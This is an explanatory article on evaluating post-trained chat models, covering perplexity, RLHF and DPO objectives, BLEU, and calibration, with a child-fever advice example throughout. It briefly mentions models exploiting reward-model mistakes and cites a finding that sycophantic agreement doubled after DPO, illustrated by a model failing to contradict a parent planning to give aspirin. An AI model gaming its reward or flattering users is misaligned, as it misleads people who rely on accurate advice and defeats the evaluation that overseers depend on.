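# Evaluating post-trained language models on open-ended tasks when likelihood-based metrics fail

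## Post-trained chat models and tasks with many acceptable answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer requests in conversation. Evaluating a chat model means measuring how well it answers, usually to compare it with another model or an earlier version of itself. An answer key is nearly all that's needed to grade arithmetic or a quiz. But people also ask chat models for advice, explanations, letters and stories, which have no answer key. Researchers evaluate these responses using human ratings, votes between pairs of responses, checklists, and other language models acting as judges. Knowing what the models learn in training helps explain why these measures often disagree.

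### From tokens to texts

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

The same numbers yield a probability for a whole text. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the model multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

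P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after "Give her plenty of" a model assigns probability 0.6 to "fluids", then 0.5 to "and", then 0.2 to "rest". The three-token continuation has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of a response to a request is the same kind of product, starting at the response's first token and treating the request as given. A response of forty tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a trillion. Such a response can be ordinary, because the model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible sentences, many of them equally sensible.

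### How a base model becomes a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the probability of each next token in trillions of tokens of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given a quiz question, it may well produce more quiz questions, because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, that is what usually follows a quiz question in the training data. Lambert gives an example in which a base model and a chat model both produce the correct fact but differ in what they write around it. Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, gives the name and the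 dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training includes every step that produces this change. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which shows the model requests paired with good responses and maximizes the probability of those responses, token by token. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, but only over the response tokens.

Next comes learning from preferences. People, or nowadays often other models, compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those comparisons train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and the chat model then learns to maximize

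average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved and β sets the price of moving them. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. The effect of this stage can be large: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls that people preferred the responses of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to those of much larger base models with carefully written prompts.

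The newest stage of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which maximizes how often the model's output passes an automated check, such as whether a math answer matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public records of every training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and that SFT, DPO and RLVR together took about nine days. The team used one suite of tests for the base model and a different one after post-training. Training recipes have since grown more elaborate. Lambert describes 2026 models whose makers train several domain specialists and then distill them into a single model, with reinforcement learning taking a rising share of the computation.

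For evaluation, the important change in training comes after SFT. Pretraining and SFT reward a model for giving high probability to existing text. Later stages mostly reward it for producing responses that score well, which it can do by settling on one good way of answering and dropping the rest. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in models with seven billion parameters. Across 16 sampled outputs for each of 500 inputs, RLHF models gave markedly less varied outputs than SFT models, although they handled unfamiliar kinds of input better. Such a model may be a better assistant but a worse predictor of what people write, so perplexity, the standard likelihood-based score for base models, can be a misleading measure of its quality.

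### Open-ended tasks

An open-ended task is a request that many different responses would satisfy. For example, Lambert asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems, but nothing in the request determines which is better. By contrast, when a model is asked for 17 × 6, a program can compare its output with 102. Multiple-choice questions are even easier to check, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The evaluator only needs to see whether it gives the correct option's letter a higher probability than the others.

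Requests with many acceptable answers are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having a single valid answer, so about three in four were open-ended. The sample included only short, single-message queries in English, so the ratio may not hold for all use. Creative writing was the largest category, but more than a fifth of the open-ended queries asked for an explanation of a concept, and a similar share asked for help learning a skill. Practical guidance makes up 28.8% of ChatGPT conversations worldwide, according to OpenAI figures cited in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that health is also a large part of personal use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

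So take a parent who writes that her four-year-old has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. Here is a brief response:

> Give her plenty to drink and let her rest. If she's uncomfortable, give children's paracetamol at the dose on the label. Call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days or she gets worse, and get emergency help if she's hard to wake, struggling to breathe or has a stiff neck.

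And here is a fuller one:

> I'm sorry she's poorly. Fever is very common at this age and usually passes within a few days, so you can probably look after her at home. It helps to offer drinks often and check on her during the night. You don't need to sponge her down. If she's distressed, paracetamol or ibuprofen will help, but she shouldn't have both unless a clinician tells you to give them. She shouldn't have ibuprofen if she has asthma or chickenpox or is dehydrated, and she should never have aspirin. If you're worried at any point, it's best to ring your doctor, even today. She needs emergency care straight away if she has a stiff neck, a rash that doesn't fade when you press a glass on it, a first seizure or trouble breathing, or if she is confused or hard to wake.

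Both responses are acceptable. The fuller one is more than twice as long, warmer, and much more cautious. A parent who has been through this before may want the brief one at three in the morning, while a first-time parent may want the fuller one. But a response that recommended aspirin would be wrong whatever its tone, since doctors advise against aspirin for anyone under sixteen. Open-ended tasks tend to have a few hard constraints and many acceptable responses that satisfy them.

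### Why a reference answer does not settle it

When these responses are scored by comparison with a reference answer written by a trustworthy source, the score can depend on which source is chosen. Trustworthy sources disagree, for example, about when a child's fever warrants a call to the doctor. The British public health service's *High temperature (fever) in children* tells parents to phone for urgent advice once a high temperature has lasted five days. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Fever* (2022) tells them to call the doctor at three days for a child of two or older, and at 24 hours for a younger one. The brief response above matches the American threshold, so it would lose a point if the British page were the reference.

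Differences in wording are a bigger problem than differences in substance. The British page recommends paracetamol, while the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Fever Without Fear* recommends acetaminophen. These are two names for the same drug, but a program that compares words counts them as different.

Metrics based on word overlap can score a dangerous response above a safe one. Suppose the reference is "Give her plenty of fluids and do not give her aspirin." One model writes "Give her plenty of fluids and give her aspirin." All nine of its words occur in the reference, and so do seven of its eight pairs of neighboring words. Another model writes "Offer drinks often, and avoid aspirin." Only two of its six words ("and" and "aspirin") and none of its five pairs occur in the reference. The dangerous response scores much higher because it differs from the reference only by leaving out "do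 not", even though this reverses the advice about aspirin.

Researchers automated this kind of comparison long before chat models, with BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004). BLEU measures how many of an output's word sequences occur in a reference and penalizes short outputs, while ROUGE measures how much of the reference the output recovers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that both remain standard in the tasks where they were first used, BLEU in translation and ROUGE in summarization. In both tasks, the source text determines most of what a good output must contain.

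Word overlap can still help predict which chat responses users prefer. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took about 900 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, and had other language models write references. They predicted that the user would prefer the response with the higher BLEU score. With five references, the prediction was right 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response was right 65.1% of the time, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters did only slightly better than BLEU (the paper gives 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another). BLEU evidently works here because good references share facts and formatting with good responses.

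However, this result depends heavily on having good references. When a single weak model wrote them, agreement fell to 60.9%, below that of the length rule. Overlap also did poorly on math and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different. The scores also mean little on their own. In one of the paper's examples, a correct response gets 0.18 out of a possible 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.10. This ranks the pair correctly, but a score of 0.18 gives little indication of whether the response can be trusted.

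Measuring the probability a model assigns to a reference answer also doesn't work when a task has many valid answers because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, there is no single target text. This is why open-ended tasks rely on "preferences, rubrics, or live comparison", as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes.

### What an evaluation is for

Whether a measure is any good depends on the decision it has to support. A company choosing between two models needs a ranking. Tests with answer keys give one, but not necessarily the right one for open-ended use. In the headline results that Ettinger and colleagues report for their largest model, 15 of the 16 tests cover math, reasoning, coding, precise instruction-following and knowledge, and one covers chat. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 92.6 on the MATH benchmark and 26.2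 on the chat test; Qwen 2.5 32B scores 80.2 and 81.9. Anyone choosing a model to advise parents would get opposite recommendations from the two columns. (The chat test relies on a language model as judge, so its verdict needs checking too.)

A team that has just retrained its model also needs to know whether anything got worse, which an overall score can hide. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through post-training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement, going along with what the user says at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through RLVR. A math benchmark would not show that the model had become less likely to contradict a parent who says she is about to give her child aspirin. Small regressions are hard to detect even with the right test. Lambert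 reports that for most post-training tests in the Olmo 3 project, scores had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points with the set-up held constant. For the noisiest of these tests, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point drop may be due to chance.

A clinic that wants to offer parents a chat model needs to know whether its responses are good enough, and it cannot learn this from a ranking. Raters can prefer one of two responses about a child's fever even when both fail to mention stiff neck and rash as warning signs. Checking the responses against a rubric, or list of criteria, would reveal the omission if the rubric included those signs. But if the rubric covers only the essentials, a brief response and a fuller one can both pass, and the clinic will not learn which one parents would rather read.

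## Likelihood and perplexity, and why they misrank chat models

Researchers compare base models by the probability each one assigns to human-written text. The method needs no raters or answer key, only text that the models haven't seen in training. When chat models are scored the same way, by the probability they assign to a set of good answers, a chat model usually ranks below the base model it came from, even when people much prefer the chat model's responses.

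### Log-likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte

The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to it. Since that probability is a product over tokens, the log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. These are negative, and longer texts have more of them to add up. To get a positive number that doesn't simply grow with length, researchers flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

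perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log P(x₁ … xₙ))

The model in the earlier example gave the continuation "fluids and rest" a probability of 0.06. The natural logarithm of 0.06 is −2.81. Dividing by the three tokens and changing the sign gives 0.94, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of about 2.55, where lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens at every step would have a perplexity of exactly k, so on this text the model did about as well as one choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

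Bits per byte starts from the same log-likelihood, but takes logarithms to base 2 and divides by the number of bytes the text occupies in a file:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

With a space before each word, "fluids and rest" is 16 bytes. Since −log₂ 0.06 is 4.06, the score is 4.06/16, or about 0.25 bits per byte. A compression program using the model's predictions could shrink the text to roughly that many bits per byte.

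### Why these scores suit base models

Pretraining minimizes the average negative log-likelihood of its training text, so perplexity on fresh text of the same kind measures how well a model does what it was trained to do. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that minimizing this quantity amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the text and that of the model. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. In symbols,

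average negative log-likelihood = entropy of the text + KL(text ‖ model).

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, so it is the same whichever model scores the text. When two base models score the same text, the one with the lower average loss is therefore closer to how people write.

Even for a base model, lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct predictions, because perplexity depends on both accuracy and confidence. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while another answers with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The more accurate model has a perplexity of about 2.5 and the less accurate one about 1.8, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) works out how much more accurate a more confident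 model must be to have the lower perplexity.

They also prove that averaging can hide mistakes. Their proof covers a broad class of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, copying strings of zeros and ones. If such a model can copy every beginning of some endless string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though the logarithm of its perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. A single wrong bit hardly affects an average over thousands. In a long enough answer, averaging would also hide the missing "do not" in the earlier aspirin example.

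### What the comparison assumes about chat models

Ranking chat models by the probability they give to reference answers rests on three premises:

1. The probabilities are comparable between models.
2. A better model gives good reference answers more probability.
3. The probabilities are honest reports of the model's uncertainty.

Honesty in this sense means calibration, which post-training can also damage. But the other two premises already cause problems for the comparison.

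### Whether the probabilities are comparable

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models both give "fluids and rest" a probability of 0.06, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six. Their perplexities are 2.55 and 1.60, although they predicted the text equally well. Bits per byte solves this problem by dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens, and the phrase has 15 bytes under either tokenizer.

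Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) note in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that log probabilities also depend on the length of the text and how common its words are. The fuller of the two fever responses would have a far lower total probability than the brief one just because it has more tokens. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but then a long answer padded with predictable phrases can score better than a short, direct one. The text before the answer also affects the score. Chat models are trained on requests wrapped in special markers, which appear rarely or never in base models' training data. An evaluator must therefore either give the two models different inputs or give one of them an unfamiliar input.

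Evaluators can't get the necessary probabilities from many commercial models. Kauf and colleagues observed in 2024 that access to log probabilities was becoming restricted for newer models. Evaluators can't score a reference answer through an interface that returns only text, or one that returns probabilities only for the tokens the model generated. Estimating the probability by counting how often the model produces the reference answer is also impractical, because any one wording is so improbable.

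Reasoning models raise a further difficulty. Before answering, they write out a chain of reasoning, which their makers often hide from users. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning r that could come before it:

P(answer | request) = Σᵣ P(r | request) × P(answer | request, r)

Nobody can compute this sum because there are too many possible chains. An evaluator with full access to the model could sample some chains and average the results, but a few rare chains may supply nearly all of the total. Suppose one chain in a thousand leads toward the wording of the reference answer and gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while all the others give it 10⁻³⁰. The true probability is about 10⁻¹³, but an evaluator who samples a hundred chains will miss all the rare ones about nine times in ten and report 10⁻³⁰. Scoring the answer without any reasoning is easy, but people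 don't normally use the model that way.

These obstacles matter less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, especially when a chat model shares a tokenizer with its base model. Most of the experiments below compare such pairs.

### A better model can give a good answer less probability

Preference training is supposed to change the model's probabilities. The goal of RLHF, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution, the ideal preference-tuned model:

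P\*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is a response, r is its reward, and P₀ is the starting model. Z is the sum of P₀ × exp(r/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The quantity that RLHF maximizes equals β log Z − β KL(P ‖ P\*). Only the KL divergence depends on the tuned model P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P equals P\*, so P\* is the solution.

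Suppose there are only four possible answers to the parent whose child has a fever, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward is 0 for the two bad answers and 1 for the two good ones, and β is 0.5. Each good answer's weight then grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

| Answer | Reward | Base probability | Weight | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
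| Asks another question about fevers | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Recommends aspirin | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brief, correct advice | 1 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Fuller, correct advice | 1 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The share of good answers rises from 30% to 76%. But if an evaluator scores both models on human text in which the four answers occur as often as the base model predicts, perplexity per answer (not per token) rises from about 3.6 for the base model to about 5.8 for the tuned model. The tuned model improved by giving less probability to bad answers that people often write, which also raises its perplexity on that text.

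This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. On text that follows the base probabilities, ideal tuning raises the average negative log-likelihood by log Z minus 1/β times the average reward under the base model. This increase is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every answer earns the same reward.

Using only good answers as references works in this example, where tuning lowers perplexity on the two good answers, weighted by their base proportions, from about 6.3 to 2.5. But it stops working once raters prefer one good answer to the other. Suppose the fuller answer earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, and the developer halves β to 0.25. The tuned model now gives a good answer 99.8% of the time, almost always the fuller one, and the probability of the brief answer has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.035. If the reference is the brief answer, the base model scores better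 because it gives that answer more than five times the probability the tuned model does, even though 70% of the base model's answers are bad.

Real training only approximates the formula. The formula implies that a larger penalty β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, which should preserve variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, performance fell as expected, but so did the variety of responses to a given input. The formula explains why perplexity and quality can move in opposite directions, but it can't predict how far they will in a given model.

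A model can also have good perplexity and produce terrible text. Veličković and colleagues cite a 2015 result of this kind for generative models. Suppose a system produces gibberish 99% of the time and uses an excellent language model the rest of the time. The probability of any sensible text falls by at most a factor of 100, which adds no more than 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood of the whole text. For a text of 400 tokens, perplexity rises by only about 1.2%, even though a user would notice the problem within a response or two.

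### Li and colleagues' experiment

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how post-training affects next-token prediction. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo. The nine test corpora included Wikipedia, web pages and research papers, as well as news stories and papers published after the models were developed. They also included one collection of instructions with responses and three of conversations with chat assistants.

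The chat models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models. This isn't surprising for web pages and encyclopedia articles, since post-training moves a model away from such text. But the chat models also did worse on the conversations, which are much closer to the text they are meant to produce. The likely reason, based on the formula, is that RLHF raises the probability of high-reward responses rather than matching how often each kind of response occurs in a collection of conversations.

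Li and colleagues then tried to recover the lost ability. They trained both the base and chat models further on text from each corpus, but the chat models still did worse than the base models, even on conversations. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the ability isn't trivial, and the result leaves open whether it can be recovered.

Post-training changed the order in which Llama 2 models ranked tokens as well as the gaps between their probabilities, so rescaling the probabilities would not fully undo the change. The team had the models predict the last word of narrative passages and counted the wrong guesses that each model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 in the 7-billion-parameter base model to 10.0 in its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter pair. The larger chat model's top guess was still right almost as often as its base model's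 (66.5% against 67.6%).

The chat models, however, predicted their own text very well. As they generated text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, they were slightly less certain than base models. The team also sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. For a typical prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of a chat model's responses. Chat models reused long passages more than base models did, even when the team adjusted the sampling to give both similar overall variety.

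Li and colleagues call the repeated passages "anchor spans" and suggest that these work like an outline, keeping a long response coherent by making its later parts predictable. They argue that some trade-off between predicting arbitrary text and acting toward a goal may be unavoidable. The experiments show that anchor spans exist, but they do not show that coherence depends on them.

### Results on newer models

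Later work has found the same loss of predictive ability in newer models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 from a 7-billion-parameter Llama base model to its chat version, and by nearly 3 from OLMo 7B to its DPO version. However, the post-trained models were better than the base models at predicting conversational phrases and common expressions such as "have a word with".

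Kang and colleagues found the largest differences when they tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on five collections of conversations. In their full results, the post-trained version had higher perplexity on human text than its base model in all 30 model-collection pairs. Post-training raised Qwen3-14B's perplexity on Reddit conversations from 13.3 to 86.0, while its perplexity on its own text fell from 21.2 to 3.3.

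On Reddit comments, the six base models all score between 10.7 and 14.7, while their post-trained versions range from 13.4 to 129.9. Among the post-trained versions, Llama 3.1 8B ranks well ahead of the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. Anyone using this ranking to choose an assistant would mostly be selecting for how little post-training had changed the model's predictions of Reddit comments.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Kang and colleagues were studying how well models imitate users, so they scored what a person wrote next in a conversation rather than an assistant's answer. They gave base models only the conversation, but gave post-trained models instructions to continue it as the user. The Qwen3 chat models normally reason before they answer, so scoring human text without that reasoning may disadvantage them in particular.

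Prompt format probably doesn't explain everything, though. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored models on almost 26 million responses that people gave in psychology experiments. Base models assigned those responses higher probability than their post-trained versions did in nearly every direct comparison, and the effect held across several prompt formats. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap has widened with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved at predicting people's responses.

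Binz and colleagues also found that further training can improve prediction when prediction is its goal. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from earlier experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks (by 0.28 standard deviations). So the damage comes from the usual goals of post-training, not from further training itself.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the concentration of probability directly with a "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens open to a model as it writes. It is the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, so it resembles perplexity on the model's own text. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, post-training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Giving a base model a few opening words in the style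 of a chat model also reduced it. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training steers models toward low-entropy continuations already present in the base model.

Some of this happens during SFT, before preference learning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the total variation distance between models' outputs and a requested distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the two to match. In OLMo 2, this distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the increase, even though its loss is still based on likelihood. One reason may be that SFT trains the model on a much narrower range of text than pretraining does.

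How much variety a model appears to lose also depends on the measure. Kirk and colleagues found the drop in summaries using measures of wording and meaning, but not with one that counts contradictions between outputs. In initial tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference, and they suspect this is because their measures were designed for short texts.

### Likelihood and performance during DPO

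Perplexity on human text might be a poor measure simply because people write so many bad answers. DPO allows a more favorable test, since each training example includes a response that a rater preferred. One might expect a model to improve as it gives those responses more probability, but DPO's loss doesn't require this. Writing w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one, the loss is

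−log σ(β × [log(P(w)/P₀(w)) − log(P(l)/P₀(l))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the difference between the two log ratios matters. Suppose the probability of the preferred response halves during training while that of the rejected response falls to a hundredth of its starting value. The bracket grows from 0 to 3.9, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. By its own standard the training is succeeding, although the preferred response is now less likely than before.

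In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied how likelihood relates to performance. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, with six settings each. During training, they recorded the average log-likelihood of preferred responses from a validation set. They also used a reward model to estimate how often each model's own responses to 433 prompts would beat those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

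Higher likelihood of the preferred responses didn't reliably bring more wins, and neither did a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. The best results often came at middling likelihoods. In both models, a quadratic curve fitted the relationship with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Response length doesn't seem to explain this, since it had no significant correlation with likelihood. The wins are a reward model's estimates rather than people's votes, so the exact position of the peak may depend on the choice of reward model.

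Shi and colleagues suggest that higher likelihood helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Models that gave preferred responses more probability did better on trivia questions with short factual answers. Somewhat lower probability went with more varied text and more wins on the broader set of prompts, but performance dropped when likelihood fell too far. A developer who chose the version with the highest likelihood might therefore get a model that is better at trivia but worse at the requests most people make.

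### Plausible sentences before and after tuning

Experiments by Kauf and colleagues show that likelihood still carries information after post-training. They gave models pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", and checked whether the more plausible one got the higher probability. Because the two sentences in this pair contain the same words, length and word frequency largely cancel out. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters.

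On easier pairs, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, every version was right at least 93% of the time, and tuning made little difference. On the harder pairs, where both participants were people, tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy from 82% to 73% and Falcon's from 79% to 74%, while MPT's stayed at 71%. Human ratings were right in 95% of these harder pairs.

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly which sentence was more plausible. On the same hard pairs, the base version of Mistral was right 63% of the time and the tuned version 84%. Tuning had improved Mistral's answers, even though it had made Mistral worse when judged by sentence probabilities. Asking wasn't reliable in general, since Falcon and MPT did no better than chance on any of the prompts and Mistral's results varied widely with the wording. But someone choosing between the two versions of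 Mistral to answer questions would have picked the wrong one if they had relied on the probabilities alone.

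## What calibration means for a free-text answer

Comparing chat models by their probabilities also assumes that those probabilities accurately reflect each model's uncertainty. The usual test is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is easy to test on a multiple-choice quiz, but harder when a model can word one answer in thousands of ways, because an evaluator first has to decide which number counts as the model's confidence.

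### Confidence and calibration error

The standard definition comes from work on classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. For Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier that gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. This condition covers only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts it with full calibration, which also requires the probabilities of all the other options to match how often they are correct.

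No test set has enough answers at every exact confidence to check the definition directly, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes as the metric that publications usually report, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

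Here is the calculation for 100 made-up answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.92 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.11. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. If all 100 answers were in a single bin, average confidence would be 0.77 and accuracy 0.70, and the ECE would drop to 0.07 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The ECE therefore depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.12 here), for uses where poor calibration in even one confidence range could do harm.

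Calibration matters for deciding whether to trust a model's probabilities, but it doesn't measure how good the model is overall. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 99% confident has a worse ECE but is far more useful.

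### Four numbers called confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. At least four different numbers could pass for its confidence in the answer.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the next token. On a multiple-choice question, that token is a letter that stands for the whole answer, and *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that larger models are well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. In free text, the first token may be "The", and its probability depends more on how the model phrases the answer than on whether it knows the answer.

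The probability of the whole string can understate a model's confidence in an answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. The model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15, the model answers Paris 70% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.35. The problem gets worse as answers get longer.

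Semantic confidence avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing. Nobody can list all those strings, so evaluators estimate the total by sampling many answers and measuring the share with each meaning.

Finally, a model can state its confidence in words, for example by adding "I'm 95% sure". That statement is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model would give the same answer again. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that even a model fine-tuned to state its confidence gave different confidence levels in responses that contained the same answer.

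In this example, the model's confidence in Paris could be 0.35, 0.70 or 0.95, depending on the method. A claim that a model is calibrated means little unless the method is stated.

### From fifty samples to one confidence

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are calibrated in the meaning of their answers. Their definition uses a "collapsing function" B, any rule that sorts answers to a question into classes. A suitable B puts "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in the same class. The model and B together then act like a classifier, so the ordinary definition of calibration applies.

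Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the capital of France 50 times, sampling each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. B sorts 35 answers into Paris, 10 into Lyon and 5 into Marseille. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest class, 35/50 = 0.70. The semantic accuracy is 1 because the largest class matches the reference answer, and it would be 0 if the largest class were Lyon.

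A single question can't show whether the model is calibrated. A correct answer given with a confidence of 0.70 doesn't make that confidence wrong, just as rain doesn't make a 70% forecast wrong. The evaluator has to repeat the procedure on many questions and check whether the most common answer is right about 70% of the time when its share is around 0.70. This measures the accuracy of a vote among samples, but a parent who asks about a fever normally sees only one sample, which may not be the most common answer.

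In practice, B is often another language model. Nakkiran and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to reduce trivia answers, and math answers written as full sentences, to short answers. For trivia, they also had it judge whether pairs such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" were equivalent. Such judgments can be inconsistent: one response may match a second, and the second a third, without the first matching the third. Yu and colleagues therefore go through the responses in order, adding each to the first class whose first member it matches, or starting a new class if there is none. When the judgments conflict, a different order could give different classes.

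The largest share is also slightly too high on average. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 0.5, but one answer will usually lead by chance. The leader's share averages about 0.62 in 10 samples and 0.56 in 50. To correct this, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in a second. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, though that answer may not be the model's most likely one. They prove that both methods approach the true value as the number of samples grows.

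Even with the same samples and classes, researchers don't all calculate confidence the same way. Yu and colleagues use semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the classes:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of class) × log(share of class)

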